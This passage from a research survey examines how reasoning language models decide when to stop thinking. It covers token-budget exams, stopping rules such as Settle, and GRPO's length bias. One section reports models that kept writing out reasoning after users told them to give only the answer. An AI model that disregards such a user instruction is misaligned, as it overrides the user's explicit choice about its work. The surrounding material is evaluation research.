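$$M(T') - M(T) = \mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] + \big(\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]\big).$$

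The first term compares the same traces at successive lengths, so only changes in their answers affect it. The bracketed term measures the effect of changing which traces are in the average while the length stays fixed. The table gives the results for MATH-500 in percentage points, summed over four 512-token intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Fall or rise in the curve | Changes in answers | Changes in which traces remain |
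|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept running improved on average. Five of the curves still fell because the traces that finished were more often correct than the rest. Using those curves to set a token limit would have cut off traces that were still improving.

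Some evidence suggests that the improvement eventually levels off. Over the last 512 tokens before the limit, the 1.5B model's answers changed by −0.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.0 to 2.6. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, answers improved by 7.9 points between 4,096 tokens and the new limit, but the interval ran from −4.4 to 21.8. They therefore can't rule out that very long thinking does some harm.

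The same mistake is possible with the finding that longer traces are more often wrong. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens across all of the 1.5B model's traces, but by only 2.4 points among traces that the model ended itself. Much of the larger drop comes from traces cut off at the token limit, and harder questions may explain some of the rest.

### Accuracy lost

Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model loses a right answer by reasoning further. They took every trace in which the 1.5B model had the right answer within the first 2,048 tokens, which gave them 379 starting points, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the starting points.

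The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the 379 original traces had ended with a wrong answer. New continuations from the same points in those 12 traces kept the right answer only 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent in the other traces, so chance in a single trace can't fully explain the losses.

The 3.6 points still overstate what a stopping rule could recover. Zhou and colleagues chose points in the traces without considering how the traces ended, but they used the answer key to find right answers. Without the key, a stopping rule can't reliably distinguish traces whose current answer is right from those whose current answer is wrong, and continuing can only improve the wrong ones.

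They therefore also compared the models with an oracle that stops each trace at its best cut. It raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 percent for the 1.5B model and from 77.5 to 80.0 percent for the 7B model. These gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points amount to two traces out of 110 and two out of 80, and their 95 percent intervals reach up to 4.5 and 6.2 points. But the oracle uses the answer key, which biases its gains upward, so their small size is stronger evidence that there was little accuracy to recover. None of the practical rules they tested, 44 settings for the smaller model and 21 for the larger, improved accuracy while saving tokens.

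Guan and colleagues report a much larger average loss of 9.03 points across six models. The average loss is 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on a harder mathematics competition, 12.4 on programming problems and 17.0 on graduate-level science questions. For the 7B model that both groups tested, the MATH-500 loss is 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 from Zhou and colleagues despite differences in method. The science questions are multiple choice, and the models are probably unsure on many of them. Taking the highest of many noisy estimates inflates the loss most when a model is unsure. Answers to programming problems from the same cut may also vary a lot because programs are long. The real losses on science and programming may be larger than on mathematics, but these figures can't show by how much.

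Nguyen and colleagues corrected for noise. They picked random points in recorded traces, generated eight answers at each, and calculated how much accuracy fell from earlier points to later ones. They then subtracted the fall that random variation would produce if true accuracy never declined. The remaining fall averaged 1.2 percentage points and was largest, at 3.6, for gpt-oss-20b on one of the factual tests. So more thinking does sometimes make answers worse, but on average by far less than the oracle gaps suggest.

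### Tokens wasted

The evidence of wasted tokens is much stronger. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in 71 percent of traces on MATH-500, the model's forced answer halfway through already matched its final one. In Brown and colleagues' traces from Qwen3-4B, 87.8 percent reached the right answer early and kept it at every later cut, half of them within the first 21 percent of the response. Guan and colleagues found that 64.3 percent of all thinking tokens came after the cut with the highest measured accuracy. This figure needs some caution, because even if accuracy never changed along a trace, on average at least half of the tokens would come after the highest estimate by chance.

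All of these shares rely on hindsight, because a stopping rule has to act before it is known whether the model's answer will change. The important measure is how many tokens a rule can save without that knowledge.

Brown and colleagues tested this by training the halting policy itself. Their method, Settle, labels a cut as a place to stop if the forced answers there and at all later cuts match the last one, and as a place to continue otherwise. Training raises the probability of the closing tag at stopping places and lowers it elsewhere among the cuts, while a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original model's. The labels don't depend on the answer key, so Settle also trains the model to stop when a wrong answer would never change. The VOC rule would also stop there, since further thought wouldn't correct the answer. The trained model halts based on the trace so far,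 without probes.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. When a trace reached the token limit, Brown and colleagues forced an answer. The last column counts one point for a right answer and subtracts an illustrative 0.01 points per thousand tokens.

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.23 | 4,829 | 0.904 |
| Settle, weaker push to stop | 94.73 | 2,904 | 0.918 |
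| Settle, stronger push to stop | 93.71 | 2,356 | 0.914 |
| Original model, limit of 4,096 tokens | 87.70 | 3,115 | 0.846 |
| Original model, limit of 2,560 tokens | 80.77 | 2,314 | 0.785 |

The weaker version of Settle used 40 percent fewer tokens than the original model and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. If a correct answer is worth one point, the weaker version has a higher net value than the original at any penalty above 0.0026 points per thousand tokens. The penalty implied by the original model's stopping is therefore at most 0.0026. The 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.27 percentage points to a gain of 0.27. Even with the largest loss in that range, stopping earlier is better at any penalty above 0.0066. At a penalty of 0.01, the central estimate is that the original model loses at least 0.014 points of net value per question by not stopping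 earlier. The stronger version of Settle is the better choice only at penalties above about 0.019.

Whether accuracy rises or falls slightly depends on how one grades unfinished traces. If a trace that reaches the limit counts as wrong, accuracy rises from 93.89 to 94.38 percent because the trained model finishes more often.

Wang and colleagues found a similar saving with a different method. They trained a model to propose stopping points, and a small classifier accepted or rejected each one. Across four sets of medical and mathematical questions, the average trace shrank from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, and accuracy fell from 74.9 to 74.2 percent. Counting only these reasoning tokens, the trade is worthwhile if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than 0.002 of a correct answer.

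These savings don't carry over to every task. DEER, one of the methods in Nguyen and colleagues' audit, prompts the model for trial answers and stops its reasoning when the model's confidence in one is high enough. On the factual tests, it cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 56.9 to 46.5 percent, below the 52.4 percent the model scored with no reasoning. For most of the methods they tested, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer.

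The results for token limits suggest that most of the tokens a better halting policy could save are in traces whose answers have already settled, including many too short for a limit to affect. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original Qwen3-4B uses more tokens than the weaker Settle but loses 7 more points of accuracy. The limit shortens only the longest traces, whose answers are often still unsettled. In Zhou and colleagues' data, traces still running after 2,048 tokens gained roughly 4 percentage points per thousand further tokens with the 1.5B model and 10 with the 7B model. Continuing those traces was therefore worthwhile on average if a thousand tokens were valued at no more than about 0.04 of a correct answer for the 1.5B model and 0.10 for the 7B model.

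## Whether thinking time follows stakes and costs

A policy that weighs the value of thinking against its cost should think longer when more is at stake and less when tokens cost more. To check this on a single question, an evaluator must first set a cost per token. When a model has one token budget for several questions, the evaluator can test the policy without setting a cost.

### Equal gains from the last token

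If a model divides its token budget optimally across questions, the last token it uses on each question raises the expected score by the same amount. Suppose another thousand tokens would add 0.04 points on one question, while the last thousand used on another added only 0.005. Moving a thousand tokens from the second question to the first would gain 0.035 points with no extra computation, so the model's division was a mistake regardless of how computation is weighed against score.

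In symbols, let question $i$ be worth $v_i$ points, and let $p_i(t)$ be the chance of answering it correctly after $t$ tokens. The best division of a budget makes

$$v_i\, p_i'(t_i) = \lambda$$

for every question that receives tokens, where $p_i'$ is the gain from one more token. The number $\lambda$ is the price that the shared budget itself creates. The evaluator doesn't have to know it, only whether it is the same for every question. If the model skips a question, the first tokens there should buy no more than $\lambda$.

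The test assumes that work on one question doesn't help with another, and that each extra token helps less than the one before. If gains come in jumps, as when a long check improves the answer only once it is finished, the evaluator has to compare larger blocks of tokens. The evaluator must also average the gains over many attempts, because all the tokens used on a wrong answer look wasted in hindsight.

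An evaluator can measure these averages by giving the same model different token limits on the same questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this on mathematics problems and reports that a 32B DeepSeek model gained 3.2 percent in accuracy per 500 tokens early on, and that the gain turned negative beyond 12,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems, while the hardest ones benefited up to about 8,000. Giving every problem the same number of tokens would therefore fail the test. The losses at high token counts are less certain, because the experimenters added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, and the text it wrote after that may be worse than what it would have written unprompted.

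### Exams with one budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The prompt contained all the questions, their point values, one token budget for the whole exam and an instruction to maximize the total score. The model could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. It wrote a single reasoning trace, which could not exceed the budget, and then gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget.

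There were 50 exams of each length. Fan and colleagues reused the same questions with different point values and in a different order to see the effect of each change. They tested seven models: two DeepSeek models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the number of tokens a question received and each of three features of the question. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the questions by tokens gives the same order as ranking them by that feature, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

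| Tokens compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Points should matter most in the longest exams, where the budget forces a model to skip the most questions. Even there, points had little effect, and a question's position mattered far more. The models mostly worked from top to bottom (the correlation between position and solving order was 0.68), so they had only the remaining budget for later questions. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23 percent.

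Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models chose good questions to work on. They had each model solve every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the question's points by the tokens used. Wrong answers scored zero. They then compared the questions the model had worked on in a ten-question exam with an equal number of the questions that scored highest on this measure. The overlap averaged 59 percent, the same as choosing at random would give, whereas the overlap with the earliest questions was 76 percent. A single attempt is a noisy measure of how many tokens a question needs, which would pull the overlap towards chance. But the prompt listed the points, so a model that took them into account should still have scored somewhat above chance.

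In the same exams, the models used 32 percent of all tokens on questions they had got wrong with the large budget, a figure that relies on hindsight. Fan and colleagues report that such questions made up 24 percent of those the models worked on, but don't give their share of all the questions. On these averages, a question the model couldn't solve took about one and a half times as many tokens as one it could. The share of tokens used on unsolved questions ranged from 51 percent for the smallest DeepSeek model to 18 percent for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

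Qwen3-32B was a partial exception to the average pattern. When an exam began with the hardest questions, the correlation between the order in which it solved questions and their position in the exam was 0.55 if hard questions carried the most points, 0.26 if all questions carried equal points, and −0.25 if easy questions carried the most. So points affected which questions this model took up first, at least when they varied with difficulty. The two DeepSeek-V4 models adapted less. They still largely followed the printed order when easy questions carried the most points, so putting the hardest questions first in those exams lowered their scores by 11 to 22 percentage points at every exam length.

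Telling the models to plan how to divide the budget raised the share of questions the five smaller models worked on, from 40 to 54 percent in the longest exams. It didn't make them favour valuable questions. Their average correlation between the tokens spent on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

The closest these experiments come to a test of equal gains is comparing the model's own division of a shared budget with an equal split. For the equal split, Fan and colleagues gave the model each question separately, with that question's share of the budget as a limit. If a model had divided the shared budget in the best way, no other division could do better.

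| Exam length | Models that did better with the shared budget | Average difference in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 7 | +2.6 |
| 10 | 3 of 7 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 0 of 7 | −5.0 |

In the longest exams, every model would have done better by splitting its tokens equally among the 20 questions, regardless of difficulty or points. Part of the difference may come from seeing one question at a time, without the distraction of the other 19. But the equal split also had a disadvantage, because tokens left over from an easy question were lost.

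The pattern was the same when the models had to predict the output of short computer programs. Given 20 questions, they did substantial work on only 21 to 23 percent, in almost exactly the printed order. However, the full set of experiments covers only mathematics, and none of the seven models is a closed frontier model. The number of tokens per question is approximate because Fan and colleagues assigned each stretch of text to the last question number the model had written. The models also had no running count of their tokens to show how much of the budget was left, so they may have used too much of it on the early questions without misjudging their value, although this wouldn't explain why they ignored the points.

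### Plans made in advance

A model might divide a token budget well if it had to plan before starting, when it has no half-finished solution to continue. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested this with 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received up to about 30 problems and a token budget, and had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. In the main test, the budget was half the tokens the same model had used when working on all the problems separately. The experimenters used those earlier results to calculate how many points the plan would have earned.

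A plan scored 0 if it matched the result of taking the problems in random order, and 1 if it matched the best plan possible with full knowledge of the earlier results. Plans averaged 0.10 when only the total budget counted, but −0.60, worse than random order, when the model also had to keep to its own limit for each problem.

The second figure makes the plans look worse than they were. A problem got no credit if its limit was even slightly below the tokens the model had used before, though a model with less room might have written a shorter solution. The random order was also scored by an easier rule, with no limits for individual problems. But when Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept a model's choice and order of problems and replaced its limits with equal ones, they recovered 57 percent of the gap between the two averages. As in the long exams, the models would have done better without trying to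 tailor the tokens to each problem.

Attempting problems that were too hard doesn't fully explain the poor limits. In a separate test using only problems the model had previously solved, 66 of 71 plans still scored below zero under the strict rule.

TRIAGE can't show whether models respond to stakes, because every problem was worth one point. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta deliberately kept the points equal, since points that rose with difficulty would have revealed to the model which problems were hard.

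Training may help where prompts don't. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gives a model three problems and a strict limit of 1,024 tokens. Before answering each problem, the model must predict whether it will need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or choose to skip it. Fan and colleagues describe this as training for a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit a fixed capacity. They note that the model must still take the problems in the given order. It can skip the first problem to save tokens for a valuable third, but it can't solve the third first.

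### Difficulty and the value of thought

Models do use more tokens on harder questions, and it is tempting to take this as evidence that they weigh the value of thought. But a question can be so hard that more thought has almost no value. Suppose a question is worth $v$ points, accuracy after $t$ thousand tokens is $1 - e^{-kt}$, and the model has to set its length in advance. Horvitz and Breese's formula for the best stopping time then becomes

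$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{vk}{c},$$

where $c$ is the price of a thousand tokens. If $vk$ is no greater than $c$, the model should skip the question. The table uses a price of 0.02 points.

| Accuracy after 1,000 tokens | Best length if worth one point | Best length if worth two points |
|---|---|---|
| 86% ($k = 2$) | 2,300 | 2,600 |
| 39% ($k = 0.5$) | 6,400 | 7,800 |
| 10% ($k = 0.1$) | 16,100 | 23,000 |
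| 3% ($k = 0.03$) | 13,500 | 36,600 |
| 1% ($k = 0.01$) | 0 | 0 |

As the questions get harder, the best length rises and then falls to zero. In the top three rows, a model that simply thinks longer about harder questions would appear to weigh value against price, but it would think too long about the hopeless questions in the last row. It would also fail to think longer when the points double or the price halves, two changes that have the same effect in this formula.

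Much of the evidence about difficulty comes from comparisons with people. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared the length of a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five more open-weight models.

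Several researchers have questioned what this means. Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They concluded that the length of a reasoning trace may be a learned writing habit.

Hu and Wang followed this up with three effort levels on two gpt-oss models. Traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort on arithmetic, and the setting made only a modest difference on other tasks. The correlation with human times across tasks was 0.89 at every level. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training fixes how a model divides its tokens among questions. Because trace lengths barely changed, their data can't show whether the match with people would survive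 a larger change. The conclusion also doesn't extend to every model, since higher effort clearly raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

Hu and Wang also found that the models respond to small differences in difficulty. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as adding two numbers or three, or sums with and without carrying. The harder version got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. This makes a fixed habit of wordiness unlikely, but every sum was solvable and the reward never changed, so the comparisons can't show whether trace length follows the value of computation.

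*Are More Tokens Rational?* has the same limitation. Hu, Roshan and Varma had models work out which two of several variables determined an outcome, and made the problem larger by adding variables and observations. Responses grew steadily longer, and models switched from checking pairs one at a time to ruling pairs out as the number of variables grew, though they were not rewarded for saving tokens. But a larger problem requires more work whatever the penalty for using tokens, and Hu and colleagues varied neither that penalty nor the value of a right answer.

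Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, come closer to separating the amount of work from the difficulty of the decision. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Reasoning length grew far more with the number of letters than with how close the two counts were. This isn't necessarily a failure to stop when the answer is clear, because a model that counts exactly can't stop much earlier. With 24 of one letter and 16 of the other in random order, the result is certain only when the 21st of the more common letter appears, on average after about 34 of the 40 letters. Stopping sooner would mean accepting some risk of error, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on the stakes.

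### Attempts that fail

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares successful and failed attempts at the same question. It reanalyzes de Varda and colleagues' data, including 400 visual puzzles in which people and models had to work out a rule from examples. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer traces from models, though the correlation was weak (0.16 to 0.30). On the same puzzle, however, people's successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed traces were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones. The paper suggests that people give up on some attempts early, when further work no longer seems worthwhile, while models continue.

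Long failures don't prove that a model has a bad halting policy, because even a model following the best possible rule will have short successes and long failures if it stops as soon as it finds a convincing answer. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, and some of the difference in length may arise because wordier models are also less accurate. On a test of relational reasoning, successful traces were longer than failed ones when the models were analyzed on their own.

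The extra tokens are useful only if they raise the chance of success. The study proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts at the same puzzle, which would measure the gains that the shared-budget test compares. When Zhou and colleagues cut long traces at different points, the answers were still improving on average.

### Raising the stakes and forbidding thought

More directly, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) told several models that more depended on their answers. Mistral 7B, a small model that predates the current reasoning models, averaged 452 tokens with no such message, 440 when offered money and 470 when threatened with losing it. Its self-reported motivation before the task was 81 with no message, 85 with the offer and 89 with the threat. The threat therefore raised the model's output by about 4% and its reported motivation by about 10%.

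*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured output quality. The experimenters estimated how strongly models preferred various outcomes, then made an outcome depend on how well the model performed. Models produced no better work for outcomes they valued highly, even when the stated reward was saving 1,000 lives. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

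These results fit a policy that ignores stakes, but they have two other possible explanations. A model may have learned that such promises in a prompt are never real, so the actual stakes are the same every time. Or longer thought may not improve an essay, in which case the model has no reason to think longer, however much depends on the result. The first explanation applies less to the exams, because points are the stated measure of success on the task itself.

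An instruction not to think is like a very large penalty on each token. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that six models often reasoned in their visible answers anyway. With its thinking mode turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9 percent of responses to open-ended questions. A strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from near zero to roughly 40 percent, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode could be turned off completely. It also lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

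The extra text helped considerably in getting correct answers, so continuing to reason would often have been right at ordinary token prices. But by forbidding it, the user had in effect decided that it wasn't worth it. Models that kept reasoning were responding much more to the type of question than to how much reasoning the user was willing to accept. They reasoned least on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and most on open-ended ones.

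### The strongest models of late 2026

There is less evidence on the newest models. *R³-Bench* (2026) uses contests much like the exams above, with a single token budget and the option to skip problems. According to its title, language models struggle with them. Other benchmarks record how the latest models use resources, but they weren't designed to test whether thinking time follows stakes and costs.

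*Argo-Bench* (2026) tested models as agents on large data-analysis tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17 points from low to medium effort, 5.9 from medium to high and 4 from high to extra-high. The score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points beyond medium effort. Muse Spark made an average of 250 model calls per task, compared with 82 for Opus, and 57 percent of what it spent on querying the data went to tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100. A person might have given up on some of these tasks sooner. But as with the exam questions that models got wrong, this share is known only in hindsight, and how to interpret it depends on how many of the tasks were beyond the model.

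In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The benchmark counts its other 66 attempts as having reached the spending limit without a verified solution. Continuing was right as long as there was any chance of success, because the budget was fixed and had no other use. It would have been a poor use of money if the model could have kept what it didn't spend.

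The same experiment gives weak evidence that the model does respond to a budget. The experimenters metered GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, about half its own, and report that it paced its work to the budget it was shown. They didn't test this by varying the budget, and neither benchmark varied what a task was worth. Fan and colleagues' exams would be a suitable test for these models, because they can change what a question is worth while keeping everything else the same.

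There is better evidence that some strong models could improve how they direct their own work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, added a separate controller to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each round of work, the controller summarizes progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and either assigns the chosen step or stops. For comparison, the same models chose each step in a single call. Both versions had the same allowance of model calls, and the controller's calls counted against it.

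The controller raised the score in all 12 comparisons, by 3.6 to 4.2 points on average depending on the benchmark. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a computer program, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5 percent of tests with the controller and 63.7 percent without it. Dahal and colleagues caution that the controller also changed how the models stored and retrieved earlier work, so the gain can't all be attributed to weighing steps against the budget. Runs with the same number of calls may also use different numbers of tokens. With small budgets, the controller sometimes lowered the score because its own calls left too few for the task.

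## Finding the cause of a deviation

A model may keep thinking after the benefit no longer justifies the computation, and the repair depends on the cause. If training penalized computation too lightly, the developer can retrain the model with the right penalty. If the model overestimates the benefit of further thinking, its estimates need to be more accurate. Neither repair is enough if when the model stops doesn't depend on the value of further computation.

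### Six possible causes

The model may be stopping at the right point for a different penalty per token. Many training rewards do not penalize most tokens. The reward in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for a correct answer and deducts nothing for length until a response comes within 4,096 tokens of a limit of 32,768. The deduction then grows by about 0.07 points per thousand tokens. A policy that maximized this reward would not stop early to save tokens within the first 28,672.

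Other rewards penalize length unevenly. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that reads a model's trace and inserts instructions to speed up, skip steps or stop. Correct attempts earn a bonus that falls from its maximum for the shortest correct attempt at a question to zero for the longest. An extra thousand tokens therefore removes the whole bonus if the correct attempts range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but only a tenth of it if they range from 5,000 to 15,000. Wrong attempts receive the same penalty whatever their length.

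Free tokens also leave the stopping point undetermined once the answer has settled, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

A second possible cause is a wrong forecast. If a model predicts that another thousand tokens will add 0.05 points, it will continue when the penalty for using them is 0.02 points, even if they would actually add only 0.005.

Looking only one step ahead makes a policy stop too early, so it can't by itself explain why a model thinks too long. But it may explain why the same model stops too soon on other questions.

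The model's internal state may also lack the information needed to decide whether to halt, such as whether a trace is promising or stuck. Even the best policy would then waste tokens on stuck traces or abandon promising ones.

Training may reward length by accident, through the formula that turns scores into updates and not through the scores themselves.

Finally, a model's stopping may not depend on the value of further computation at all. The model may stop when its trace resembles a finished solution, or when it reaches a typical length for that kind of question. This is consistent with the exams with a shared token budget, where points barely affected how models divided their tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely shortened a small DeepSeek model's responses by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss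 of accuracy on MATH-500. Such words may trigger another check without any estimate of its value. But a model trained with no penalty for token use would also produce about 1,000 tokens it didn't need, so this result is consistent with more than one cause.

### Predictions and tests

A deviation can have more than one of these causes. A penalty on computation during training and an accidental reward explain how a policy arose, while the other four causes describe how it works, so a full diagnosis may need one cause of each kind.

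| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different price in training | One implied price fits all questions with equal stakes, but it isn't the evaluator's price | Compare implied prices across questions, then retrain at the evaluator's price | Implied prices agree, and retraining moves them to the new price |
| Wrong forecast | Stops respond to price and stakes but come too late where the model expects too much | Compare forecasts with measured gains, then put the measured gains in the prompt | Forecasts are too high, and the correct figures bring earlier stops |
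| One-step horizon | Early stops before delayed gains, no late stops | Offer a case where two steps pay but one doesn't | The model takes a single profitable step but not the profitable pair |
| Missing information | Similar stops in states with different prospects | Try to read the measured gain from the activations, then state the missing fact in the prompt | The reading fails, and stating the fact improves the stops |
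| Accidental reward for length | Depends on the formula; one common formula lengthens wrong answers but not right ones | Train two copies that differ only in the formula | Only one copy shows the excess |
| Stopping that ignores value | Stops follow wording, question type or length | Change the price and the stakes, add thought that can't alter the answer, vary the tokens already spent | Changes in value leave the stops alone, while irrelevant changes move them |

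A model that does not respond to a stated penalty on computation may still have learned a fixed one, because it never had to read the penalty from a prompt. The first test therefore compares implied penalties across questions.

An evaluator could ask the model to guess a fair coin toss and deduct points for each token it uses. Reasoning can't improve the guess, so the model should answer immediately, however small the deduction.

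For the two-step case, suppose the right answer depends on whether the results of two calculations have the same parity. Each result is equally likely to be odd or even, a right answer earns one point, and each calculation deducts 0.1 points. After one calculation the chance of being right is still 50 percent, so the first step has a myopic VOC of −0.1. Doing both calculations makes the answer certain, for a net gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A question that needs only one calculation, with a deduction of 0.2 points, has the same net gain and serves as a control.

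The evaluator can vary the number of tokens already generated by inserting neutral text early in a trace, then use truncation probes to confirm that this hasn't changed the accuracy of stopping now or of continuing. If every token carries the same penalty, the number of further tokens worth generating hasn't changed either. If the model then produces the closing tag sooner, its stopping point depends on the length of the trace.

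Psychologists use a similar design to study the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because one has already invested in it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b written dilemmas with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The sentence changed how often the model continued by at most 1.9 percentage points across twelve conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) measured probabilities as well as choices. Jev, an AI decision model, rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, but in the original version of the task, an earlier investment raised its average probability of investing from 1 percent to 6 or 7 percent. An evaluator should therefore record the closing tag's probability as well as the stopping point. Neither experiment varied how many tokens the model itself had already used.

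### Length as a by-product of training

The best-documented accident comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1 models. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ has score $R_i$ and length $|o_i|$ in tokens. Leaving aside a limit on the size of updates, GRPO adjusts the probability of each token in that attempt with weight

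$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones if the group contains both. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing by length favours short right answers and long wrong ones, although the score ignores length. Suppose half of the attempts are right, so the advantages are 1 and −1. Each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000. The closing tag is one of those tokens, so training discourages ending a wrong attempt at 1,000 tokens four times as strongly as ending it at 4,000. Training also encourages short right answers more strongly than long ones.

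Liu, Chen and colleagues also found division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by neither length nor the standard deviation. When they trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, its responses kept growing after the score had nearly stopped improving. Training the same model with Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter in testing. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

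Other experiments point the same way. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The effect is small and was measured on 100 school mathematics questions, and the questions a model still gets wrong after training may be harder. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) derives the more specific prediction that hard training questions should increase output length until the model solves most of them. An evaluator with access to training records could check this.

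Liu, Yin and colleagues dispute how much the bias matters in GRPO, arguing that its effects on right and wrong attempts roughly balance. They find a larger effect in GSPO, a later method that also divides by length, where the bias shortens responses. GSPO discards updates from responses whose probability has changed too much, and with common settings it discards more wrong answers than right ones. The remaining updates come mostly from right answers, for which dividing by length favours shorter responses. Under otherwise equal conditions, GRPO lengthened a Qwen model's responses and GSPO shortened them. To correct the bias, they multiply each response's contribution by its length. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training questions also made GSPO's responses grow instead of shrink. An evaluator therefore can't tell which way a model will err just from knowing that its developer divided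 by length.

Several later methods changed the formula. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long and short responses the same weight per token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, lists several other methods that use no length normalization. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates have the drawback of varying more from batch to batch.

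None of these corrections penalizes token use, which may be why further training often doesn't help. Huang and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with DeepScaleR, a version trained with more reinforcement learning, and found no substantial reduction in the number of steps after the first correct answer.

### Forecasts of success and effort

Models are often bad at predicting their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

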